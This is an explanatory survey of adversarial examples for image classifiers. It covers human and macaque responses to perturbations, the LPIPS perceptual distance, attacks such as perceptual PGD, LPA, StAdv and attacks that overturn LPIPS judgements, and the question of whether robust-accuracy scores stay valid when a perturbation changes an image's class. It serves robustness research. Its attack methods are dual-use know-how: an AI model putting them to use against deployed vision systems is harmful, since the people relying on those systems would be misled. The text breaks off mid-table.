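As a control, participants also saw pictures in which the same perturbation was turned upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its connection with the picture underneath. Among the 35 people who classified dogs and cats, 29 did worse on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on attacked pictures than on the controls. The perturbation's direction therefore mattered as well as the noise it added, but people usually still gave the right answer.

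In a further test, people had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. They might see an airplane, altered by up to 40/255 to resemble a dog, and have to call it a dog or a cat. They chose the intended class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the brief-viewing results and ran new experiments without a time limit. This is the research that Google DeepMind summarised. The table gives some of the results with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the results vary.

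| Task | Budget | Viewing time | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two classes | 32/255 | 63 or 71 ms | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the control | 0.66 |
| Choose between dog and cat | 32/255 | Unlimited | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% for the control | 0.45 |
| Choose which of two altered pictures is more like a given class | 2/255 | Unlimited | 52% chose as intended, against 50% for guessing | 0.18 |

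The second row shows that people made some extra errors even with unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that such a large perturbation may hide parts of the animal that people need to see, which would increase errors without making a cat look like a dog.

Their paired comparisons avoid most of this problem. In one experiment, 389 people compared pairs of pictures, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Over perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people chose as the attacker intended 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. A preference for the cleaner picture could not explain this result, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on the question. At 2/255, people made the intended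 choice 52% of the time, while a network that the attacker had not used made it 85.3% of the time.

When people classified single pictures instead, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so a perturbation of 16/255 could reach an L2 length of 27.8, almost as long as the perturbations that changed most answers in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. The main difference between the experiments is probably the networks that guided the attacks, although the pictures and tasks differed too.

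Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across a picture, while self-attention networks divide it into patches and relate each patch to all the others. When people chose which picture looked more like the target class, they picked the one from the self-attention networks 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edge strength.

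Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people with plenty of time might not be fooled. The brain may correct its first impression through feedback between visual areas, which brief viewing limits. Or people may remain vulnerable, but attacks computed on networks without such feedback may not work on them. Gaziv and colleagues' later results give some support to the second explanation. Changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds barely changed the disruption, and no random patterns followed the pictures to interrupt processing. They did not test unlimited viewing, so people might still recognize the original animal if they studied the picture for longer.

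### Large neural responses to nearly invisible changes

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust network to change the activity of neurons in macaques (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*). They usually recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects.

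On the first day, a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the team fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the recordings and used it to perturb new photographs. They designed each perturbation to increase activity at one site, or in a chosen combination of sites, without changing the rest of the activity. The monkey saw the original and altered photographs the next day.

At one site, the original photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the altered ones produced 514 on average. Across four experiments with three monkeys, the intended change in activity averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change. But the researchers saw little difference between the altered photographs and the originals.

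They suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to similar perceptions. A large response from visual neurons is therefore weak evidence that a picture has changed class. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment did not test what they saw. The search limited side effects on other sites but not the size of the pixel changes, so it is unclear how the perturbations compare with any epsilon-ball.

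### Whether people are mistaken or the class has changed

If people say an altered photograph of a dog shows a cat, they may have misread a picture of a dog, or the picture may now show a cat. "Dog" is still the right answer in a robustness test only in the first case.

Elsayed and colleagues treated the original label as correct and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change the true class. They argued that people with no time limit would generally still give the original label, and invited readers to check this by looking at the examples. Four of the six people who briefly saw one altered image of a spider answered "snake". On this view, a quick answer is a mistake if the same person would correct it after looking for longer.

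That test doesn't work if people still say "snake" after looking carefully. Elsayed and colleagues point out that anyone who claims to have fooled people who had unlimited time to look needs a better standard of truth than people's own labels.

If people look carefully at an altered photograph and see a different animal, it would be odd to overrule them by keeping the original label. Even if the camera recorded a dog, the altered pixels are no longer a record of that scene. When a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in Tramèr and colleagues' example, nobody would say that a viewer who answers "pineapple" is wrong. The labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also depend on what people see in the photographs.

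By this standard, many of Gaziv and colleagues' targeted pictures with a perturbation of length 30 have probably changed class, since people chose the intended animal far more often than chance and the effect did not depend on showing the pictures very briefly. The remaining doubt comes mostly from the task, which did not let participants answer "both" or "neither", or name an animal in their own words. A dog with some of a cat's features might therefore count as a cat.

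Some altered pictures may have no single right label. In another experiment, Gaziv and colleagues pushed photographs towards two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and the resulting pictures often had recognisable features of both. Either "frog" or "bird" would then be defensible, and the original label might be too if enough of the original animal remained.

People can also disagree about the same picture. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied this with digits close to the boundary between two classes. The researchers adjusted networks to individual participants, using about 200 answers from each, and then generated digits intended to make two people give different answers. They had some success, which suggests that the disagreement is partly predictable and not just careless guessing. Anyone measuring the class-change distance for such pictures has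 to decide how many people must give the new label before the class counts as changed.

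## Replacing pixel distance with learned perceptual distance

Some changes are large in pixel distance but hard to see, such as the shift and rotation of the dog and horse photographs that Sharif and colleagues describe. Suppose a 224 by 224 photograph has a straight vertical edge from top to bottom, with black on one side and white on the other. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel switches 224 pixels between black and white. Each pixel has three color values, so 672 values change by 1, and the L2 length of the perturbation is √672, or about 26. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of at most 6.1.

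A slight change of colour can also fall outside the ball. Raising every red value by 10 levels produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 224 × 10/255, or about 8.8, and exceeds the L-infinity budget at every pixel. Someone who had never seen the original would probably think the photograph was taken in warmer light.

An attacker can use such changes to fool a classifier. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested networks against two such attacks. ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives all pixels of the same colour in a picture the same new colour. StAdv (Xiao et al., 2018) moves pixels by small distances and penalises shifts that separate neighbouring pixels.

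On CIFAR-10, recolouring reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.4%. A network adversarially trained on L-infinity perturbations was 54.5% accurate against recolouring, slightly more than its 49.0% against AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 4.8% accurate against StAdv. The team also tested networks on ImageNet-100, which has a hundred of ImageNet's classes, with the attacks set to strengths at which people noticed them about equally often. The L-infinity-trained network's accuracy there was 55.7% against L-infinity attacks, 37.5% against recolouring and 4.6% against StAdv.

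Developers could train a model on every known kind of attack, but an attacker may invent a new one. A distance measure that matched human perception could cover both known and new attacks with a single limit.

### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed comparing pictures by how a neural network responds to them. Their distance, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), works as follows:

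1. Run both pictures through the same network and record its activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Scale every list to a length of 1.
3. At each position, subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

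In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = sum over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a − a₀)‖² ]

where a and a₀ are the scaled lists for the two pictures at the same position, w_l is the list of weights for the layer, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose the lists at one position are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each entry. With weights of 1, the squared length of the difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second list were (6, 8) instead, it would scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the difference would be zero. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative sizes of the activations at a position, not on their overall strength.

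### Fitting the weights to people's judgements

To choose the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each one, a participant saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and took about three seconds to choose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts and compression, as well as the flaws that neural networks leave when they remove noise or restore colour.

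A small second network took the two LPIPS distances and predicted which version people would choose. Training adjusted the weights to improve these predictions but did not change the network that supplied the activations. With VGG, an older image classifier, LPIPS had only 1,472 weights to learn.

A distance's score on each test case is the share of people who agree with it. If four out of five people chose the left version, a distance that also puts the left version closer scores 80%. Guessing would score 50% on average, and a typical person scores 73.9%, because people often disagree.

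*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports scores for several distances on these cases, and separately on the 12,227 where all five people agreed. The table includes DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), a learned distance from 2020 that compares summaries of whole activation maps instead of comparing the maps position by position. AlexNet, like VGG, is an older classifier.

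| Distance | All cases | Unanimous cases |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 79.7% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 69.8% | 92.4% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 68.1% | 89.8% |
| DISTS | 68.9% | 91.3% |

Across all cases, LPIPS with AlexNet closes about 60% of the gap between L2 and a typical person. When people are unanimous, LPIPS is wrong less than half as often as L2.

Most of this advantage comes from the original network, not the fitted weights. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet scored 68.9% even with all of these weights set to 1, while networks with random activations did little better than pixel distances. When they trained the whole network, it matched human judgments better on the kinds of distortion in the training data but worse on the output of real image-processing programs. They suggest that any network that learns the important structure of images will also learn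 roughly which images people find similar.

Later work complicates this explanation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) proposes a distance that uses no deep network and cites a 2022 finding that better classifiers can produce worse versions of LPIPS.

### An attacker limited by LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to define what an attacker may do, which they call the neural perceptual threat model. Ideally, the attacker could make any change that people can't see. If d*(x, x′) is how different two pictures look to people and ε* is the point at which they notice, the rule would be d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Since nobody can compute d*, they replaced it with LPIPS. An altered picture x′ is then a successful attack on a classifier f if

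f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where y is the original label. Their version of LPIPS sets all the weights to 1 and takes the square root of the total, so its values aren't comparable with ordinary LPIPS scores. The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier under attack.

Finding such pictures is harder than searching an epsilon-ball, because the shape of the permitted set depends on a neural network. Their first attack, perceptual PGD, takes the step δ that raises the classifier's loss most for a given change in LPIPS. For a small step, the change in the activations is approximately Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each activation changes with each pixel value. If g is the gradient of the loss and η is the permitted step size, the attack has to

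maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η

and the best step points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Suppose a picture has only two values. Raising either one increases the loss equally, but changing the first moves the activations twice as far. Then g = (1, 1), JᵀJ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the best direction is (1/4, 1), so the attack changes the second value four times as much as the first. This raises the loss 25% more than changing both values equally at the same LPIPS distance. For real pictures the matrix is too large to invert, so the attack finds the step approximately, then moves the picture back within the limit if the step exceeds it.

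The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It searches for the picture that maximises

loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The loss is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. With a limit of 0.5 and λ = 10, the penalty is 1 for a picture at a distance of 0.6 and 0 for a picture at 0.4. The attack adjusts λ to search for a picture within the limit that fools the classifier.

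Perceptual adversarial training follows the same nested optimisation as Mądry and colleagues' method, but the attacker searches within an LPIPS limit instead of an epsilon-ball. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a faster version of LPA that uses a fixed schedule for λ and doesn't project the result back within the limit, so some training images exceed it. If LPIPS uses the classifier's own activations, the distance also changes as the classifier learns.

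### Which perturbations people noticed

Using LPIPS assumes that it tracks what people notice in attacked pictures, which differ from the blurred and compressed patches that people judged in the original data. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet-100. They showed people a photograph and an altered version of it, in either order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. People then said whether the two pictures were the same or different.

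The test covered seven attacks at three strengths each: L-infinity, L2, recolouring, StAdv, an attack on JPEG compression, and the two LPIPS attacks. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs. They called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time, so they probably did see a difference in most of the altered pairs they called different.

For each attack and strength, the team compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of people who noticed the attack. When LPIPS used AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better with people's answers than L2 did.

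LPIPS did much better than the network embeddings Sen and colleagues tested. They used only a network's last hidden layer, whereas LPIPS combines several layers. Their perturbations were also more varied. The attacks in the newer test mostly spread their changes widely, so a distance measure had fewer ways to fail.

The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image. An LPIPS limit could work for an attack on average and still allow some obvious changes.

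### Robustness to attacks left out of training

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their training method with ordinary adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and recolouring attacks. The L2 budget is 1, twice the usual, and the LPA limit is 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 of 1 | StAdv | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
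|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Strongest of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, classifier's own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
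| LPIPS, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The LPIPS networks were trained without any of the four attacks, yet they withstood the combination at least as well as a network trained on all of them. On ImageNet-100, where the combination also included the JPEG attack, the best LPIPS network kept 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training.

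The LPIPS networks resisted a broader range of attacks, but against the standard L-infinity attack they scored about 20 points lower than the network trained on it. The LPIPS network that did best on the combined attacks also scored 15 points lower on unaltered pictures than the L-infinity network.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the breadth by measuring how far each attack moves images. Pixel distances varied enormously between attacks, so a pixel limit would have to be very large to include recolouring and StAdv. LPIPS distances were similar across the attacks, so one moderate limit covered them all. Nearly every image that an L2 or StAdv attack could get misclassified was also vulnerable to LPA.

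LPA reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. If people couldn't see these changes, almost all of the attack's successes are real failures by the networks. But the visibility test used large photographs, so it doesn't establish how visible a change within the 0.5 limit can be on a 32-by-32 picture. Some of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 may therefore have produced pictures that no longer match their labels.

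### Changes that people can't see and changes that keep the class

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two sets of attacks. The first contains only changes that people cannot see, and their limit on LPIPS distance approximates this set. The second, which Brown and colleagues described in 2018, contains any picture that a classifier and people label differently. If a conspicuous sticker on a picture of a cat fools the classifier, the attack belongs only to the second set, because people notice the sticker but still see a cat.

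Restricting the attacker to changes that people can't see keeps the original labels correct, but the test leaves out visible changes that leave the class the same, such as adding a sticker.

If the perceptual limit is high enough for people to notice changes, the tester needs separate evidence that the image's class is unchanged, as with a pixel budget. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether two pictures were the same, so the answers don't show whether the class changed. A picture that people call different from a photo of a cat could show a grainy cat or a dog.

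The judgements behind LPIPS are also poorly suited to detecting changes of class. Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level qualities and pay less attention to what the picture showed. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels may contain fur or grass but no recognisable animal. The fitted weights may therefore be good for comparing blur with noise but not for comparing a noisy goldfinch with a pineapple.

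LPIPS also averages over positions. In the early layers, each activation depends on only a small area of the picture. If an attacker replaces a bird that covers 1/31 of a photograph with a pineapple, about 1/31 of the positions in such a layer change, so the layer contributes about 1/31 of what it would if the whole picture changed as much. Replacing a small object produces a smaller L2 distance for much the same reason. Activations in deeper layers depend on larger areas and may respond more strongly to the replacement, so whether an LPIPS limit excludes the pineapple depends on the layers used as well as on the limit.

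Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The red circle belongs with the blue circle if the classes are shapes, and with the red square if they are colours. LPIPS gives the same distances in both cases. *CLPIPS* (2026), which proposes a version fitted to individual users, similarly criticises LPIPS for using one scale for everyone, although people differ in how much they care about colour, composition, content and style.

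A better learned distance could reduce these errors. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance separating every harmless change from every change of class would amount to a perfect classifier.

### Overturning a learned distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small perturbations can mislead neural networks. Ghildyal and Liu tested whether LPIPS shares this weakness. In 12,227 cases where everyone had agreed on which of two distorted pictures was closer to the original, they perturbed the picture that a distance rated as closer to try to reverse the ranking.

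Their PGD attack took up to 30 steps and could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 4 brightness levels. They also tried an attack that changes only one pixel but by a larger amount. The table gives the share of judgements that each attack overturned, among those that had matched people's. The last column shows how often each distance would still agree with people across all 12,227 cases if an attacker used PGD on every judgement that the distance had right.

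| Distance | Overturned by PGD | Overturned by one pixel | Still matches people after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 72% |

On unattacked images, LPIPS matches human judgements more often than L2 does. Under PGD it matches them far less often, and the typical change that reversed a judgement by LPIPS with AlexNet was only about 1.3 levels per value. DISTS remained the most reliable of the five metrics under PGD, but changing one pixel reversed two-thirds of its correct judgements.

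An attacker doesn't always need access to the distance being attacked. Ghildyal and Liu used StAdv to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, kept 2,726 altered pictures whose changes they judged imperceptible, and tested them on other distances. These pictures overturned 4% of L2's correct judgements, 6% of those from DISTS, and 31% of those from a version of PIM, a distance trained on neighbouring video frames without human judgements. After 20 further steps of PGD, the figures rose to 12%, 33% and 39%.

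Ghildyal and Liu assumed that people's preferences stayed the same after the attack, based on the small size of the changes and their own inspection. This assumption is plausible for most pictures, but less certain for changes near the limit of 4 levels, which participants in the bird study often noticed.

The attack shows that LPIPS can greatly overestimate a change that people hardly see. A limit based on LPIPS would then exclude some harmless pictures, which would make the test too narrow but wouldn't make the labels wrong. Labels could be wrong if a picture looked very different to people but had a small LPIPS distance from the original. These attacks only increased the LPIPS distance, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could produce such a picture.

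The visibility test by Laidlaw and colleagues gives some reassurance on this point. It included pictures that LPA and perceptual PGD had found by searching within an LPIPS limit, and the share of people who noticed those changes still rose with the LPIPS distance. However, both attacks were designed to fool a classifier, and an attack designed to make people see another animal might be more effective at doing so within the same limit.

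### What an LPIPS score means for a perturbation of 8/255

Researchers now often report LPIPS alongside a pixel budget. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, using perturbations of up to 8/255 to change a model's confidence while keeping its answer identical. To show how large the perturbations were, they also measured two ordinary operations.

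| Change to the picture | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95 | 0.006 |
| Attack within 8/255 | 0.067 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 |

By this measure, the average attack changed a picture about eleven times as much as a nearly lossless JPEG copy did, but slightly less than a tiny crop did. The average for each combination of model and question set was between 0.051 and 0.080, but the most altered picture scored 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbations as small and say that close inspection reveals some of them.

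Comparing the perturbation to the crop helps convey its size, but a similar LPIPS score doesn't mean that people are equally likely to notice the two changes. LPIPS measures how much a picture differs from its original. Someone who never sees the original has no reason to suspect that a photograph is missing two pixels at the edge, but may notice grain, as people in the bird study usually did at 8/255.

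The crop's relatively high score also shows that LPIPS still penalises slight misalignment. Ghildyal and Liu tried to correct this in 2022 with ST-LPIPS, which changes the network so that small shifts affect the score less. In their later tests, attacks computed on ordinary LPIPS were also less effective against ST-LPIPS. Combining StAdv with 20 steps of PGD overturned 13% of its correct judgements with AlexNet and 23% with VGG, compared with 43% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

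*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses LPIPS and DISTS to compare attacks with the same L1 budget. Such attacks tend to make large changes to a few values, so the researchers capped the change to any one value. With caps of 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary networks kept a median of 97% of their success, and in selected ImageNet tests the altered pictures had lower LPIPS and DISTS scores. The researchers take the lower scores as evidence of less measured distortion, but caution that the scores don't show whether people can see the changes, where the threshold of visibility lies, or which pictures people would prefer.

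## What a robust-accuracy score measures when labels can change

A tester can limit the attacker's changes to an image with a pixel norm or a learned distance. Either way, the usual test scores the classifier against the original image's label, even if a permitted change has changed the class the image belongs to.

### Two definitions of an error

Here f(x′) is the classifier's answer to an altered picture x′, y is the label of the original, and O(x′) is the label people give to x′. The classifier makes an error when f(x′) ≠ y under the original-label definition, and when f(x′) ≠ O(x′) under the human-label definition. Under either definition, a test image counts as a failure if any picture in its ball produces an error.

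Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare these definitions for any problem with a true labelling rule. They call the first "corrupted instance", because the classifier has to recover the original's label from a damaged copy. This can be a sensible aim, since a letter-sorting machine should send a smudged envelope to the address the sender wrote, even if the smudge has made an 8 look like a 3. The paper calls the second "error region", because the attacker has to find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

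The table applies both definitions to an altered photograph of a cat.

| What people see | Classifier's answer | Original-label definition | Human-label definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | right | right |
| Cat | dog | wrong | wrong |
| Dog | cat | right | wrong |
| Dog | dog | wrong | right |
| Nothing clear | cat | right | no right answer |
| Nothing clear | dog | wrong | no right answer |

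Scoring a model's answer on a perturbed cat image against the original label gives the same result as scoring it against what people see, as long as people still see a cat. If they now see a dog, the answer "cat" is correct under the first definition and wrong under the second. Robust accuracy uses the original label, so it measures agreement with people only if no permitted change alters the class.

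Diochnos and colleagues study the difference using simple rules about strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true rule is "yes if the first two digits are both 1", and a classifier has learned it exactly. If an attacker changes 111 to 011, the right answer becomes "no", and the classifier answers "no". The original-label definition counts this as an error, even though the classifier is perfect. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the answer with the true label of the altered input.

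An attacker can still cause many errors when each answer is scored against the true label of the altered input. "Adversarial Risk and Robustness: General Definitions and Implications for the Uniform Distribution" proves this for any classifier of strings of n binary digits, if all strings are equally likely and the classifier starts with an error rate of 1%. Changing about 1.17 × √n digits in a string, or 117 digits out of 10,000, is enough to raise the error rate to 50%. The paper cautions that such results don't cover data distributed the way photographs are.

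*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes counting a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the classifier's answer while a reference labeller, such as a person, still gives the original class. If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, this definition doesn't penalise the classifier for answering "dog" or for still answering "cat". The paper treats the answer "cat" as an ordinary classification error, but testers normally measure ordinary errors on unaltered pictures, so they would miss this one.

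Most researchers keep the original label because they cannot measure the human-label error. Measuring it requires labels for the altered pictures, which testers usually don't have, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out.

### The highest score for a classifier that agrees with people

Suppose that for a share q of the test images, the ball contains at least one picture that people put in another class. Now take a classifier that always gives the same label as people. For each of these images:

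1. The ball contains a picture z with O(z) ≠ y.
2. The classifier answers O(z).
3. The original-label definition counts that answer as an error.

This classifier fails on at least a fraction q of the images, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − q. If q is 5%, it can score no more than 95%. To reach 95%, it would have to give the original label to every permitted picture that people can't label. A measured score could exceed 1 − q if the attack failed to find z.

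Any other classifier faces the same choice at z. If it answers y, it fails under the human-label definition, and if it answers anything else, it fails under the original-label definition. It can therefore pass both tests on at most a share 1 − q of the images. Let R be the share it passes under the original-label definition and H the share it passes under the human-label definition. Then

R + H ≤ 2 − q

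Setting H to 1 gives the ceiling again. Rearranging the formula gives the least share of images on which the classifier must conflict with people:

1 − H ≥ R + q − 1

A true robust accuracy above 1 − q is therefore possible only if the classifier gets some altered pictures wrong.

### Digits at 0.4 and photographs at 8/255

For MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the certified robust accuracy of the network by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is 87%, and people relabelled 88% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand. A classifier that always agreed with people could score at most 12%. If both rates hold for the same images, the network must conflict with people on at least

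0.87 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.75

or 75% of them. For each of those digits, there is a permitted picture that the network provably gets wrong by people's standard.

The 87% comes from 10,000 test digits, but the 88% comes from only 50, chosen at random. With a sample that small, the true relabelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Even at 76%, the network would conflict with people on at least 63% of the digits. In the direct test, the network agreed with people on only 12% of the edited digits, which also supports the conclusion.

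For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images among 10,000, or 7.3%. By the raters' majority answers, 39% of these, about 284, belong to another class. Since q counts only those images, it is about 2.8%, which puts the ceiling at 97.2%. Counting every invalid image would put it at 92.7%.

The remaining invalid images don't clearly show anything. A classifier that agrees with people on every image they can label could still give all of these their original labels, but only by guessing well. A classifier that perceives images as people do would probably be marked wrong on many of them, so its score would fall between the two ceilings.

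Both ceilings are estimates from one attack on one network. Searching for perturbations that change people's answers could lower the ceilings, and excluding photographs that were unclear before the attack could raise them.

The record score of 73.71% is 19 points below the lower ceiling. Here R + q − 1 is negative, so the formula doesn't imply that the network disagrees with people on any image. In the 284 cases, the network gave the same answer as most raters. Counting these cases as correct would raise its score to at most about 76.6%, and the gain could be smaller because another picture in the same ball might still fool the network. Changed labels therefore explain little of the network's low score on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST at 0.4 they make a high score a sign of error.

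### Reasons to keep small epsilon-balls

Anyone can check whether an image is inside an epsilon-ball by subtracting the original and measuring the difference. Fort could therefore prove that the first attack on his defence had gone outside the ball, which broke the rule. If the rule had instead been that people must still see the same class, settling the dispute would have required a panel of viewers.

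An exact rule also lets researchers compare scores and prove robustness. Interval bound propagation, for example, works because each pixel's permitted range is known in advance. Nobody has a formula for what people see, so nobody can prove that a network agrees with people throughout a region.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticises the standard test but explains why it was attractive. The test applies a known picture's label to nearby pictures, so researchers can automatically test a classifier on pictures outside the dataset. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and had helped to introduce the test, intended it as a toy problem. He and his colleagues hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

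A failure inside a small ball is also a real fault if the class hasn't changed. By the raters' rule, that was true of 72% of the pictures that fooled the record CIFAR-10 network. Goodfellow argues in a note that the number of such pictures matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them. The fast gradient sign method produces only one picture from each photograph, a tiny part of the ball, but that picture fools most undefended networks and an attacker can produce it on demand.

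### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer and colleagues object to the claim that a high score makes a system more secure. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and by 2018 had found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to watch the fight. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer who hides text in a picture designs the whole picture, so there is no original that it has to resemble.

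They also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of 0.3. Their attack left every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit unchanged, but could change the other pixels by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still legible. In a second attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network and succeeded within six tries half the time.

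Raising the budget wouldn't be a useful way to include these attacks in the test. Gilmer and colleagues note that the altered digits were so far from the originals that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain other digits.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often increases the error rate on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack easier. Whether the defence is still worthwhile depends on how often attackers use perturbations within the budget. If they account for a share π of the pictures, the classifier's overall accuracy is

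(1 − π) × accuracy on unaltered pictures + π × robust accuracy

In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence called ALP does better than no defence only if at least 7.1% of pictures are attacked. For the record CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.5%. That network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 94.78% and 0% for an ordinary network. Its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures is therefore a weak objection to it, but the calculation still assumes that attackers change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that such attackers exist.

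Borji objects that the budget doesn't match perception either. A test at one small budget rewards a network for resisting changes that people hardly see, but leaves out larger changes that people cope with easily, such as rotating the image, blurring it or hiding part of an object. He calls the setting "somewhat contrived" and thinks it has kept researchers working on kinds of network that may never be robust. His broader definition deliberately makes the problem harder, in the hope of pushing them towards different designs.

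That definition needs a true label for every altered picture, a requirement that epsilon-balls were meant to avoid. Borji would leave the label to experts or physical measurement rather than the average viewer. This choice would affect q. If a perturbation leads most people to mistake one species of bird for another, an ornithologist might still recognise the original, and the class would not have changed.

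The objections apply most strongly to using robust accuracy as a measure of security. Gilmer and colleagues exempt work that uses small perturbations to study how networks generalise or how they differ from human vision.

### Training at 16/255 and beyond

If a perturbation budget seems too small, a network can be trained with a larger one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness at 32/255 already ignore changes that matter to people. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, rejected 32/255 because attacks of that size often change the label a person would give. They chose 16/255, where some attacked pictures keep their class and others begin to look like something else. In one of their examples, a frog comes to look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the network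 to label it "frog".

They first tested established training methods at twice the usual perturbation budget. The table compares PGD training with TRADES, which trains a network to label unaltered pictures correctly and to give similar outputs for the attacked versions. The attack at 16/255 is GAMA-PGD, a strong variant of PGD.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
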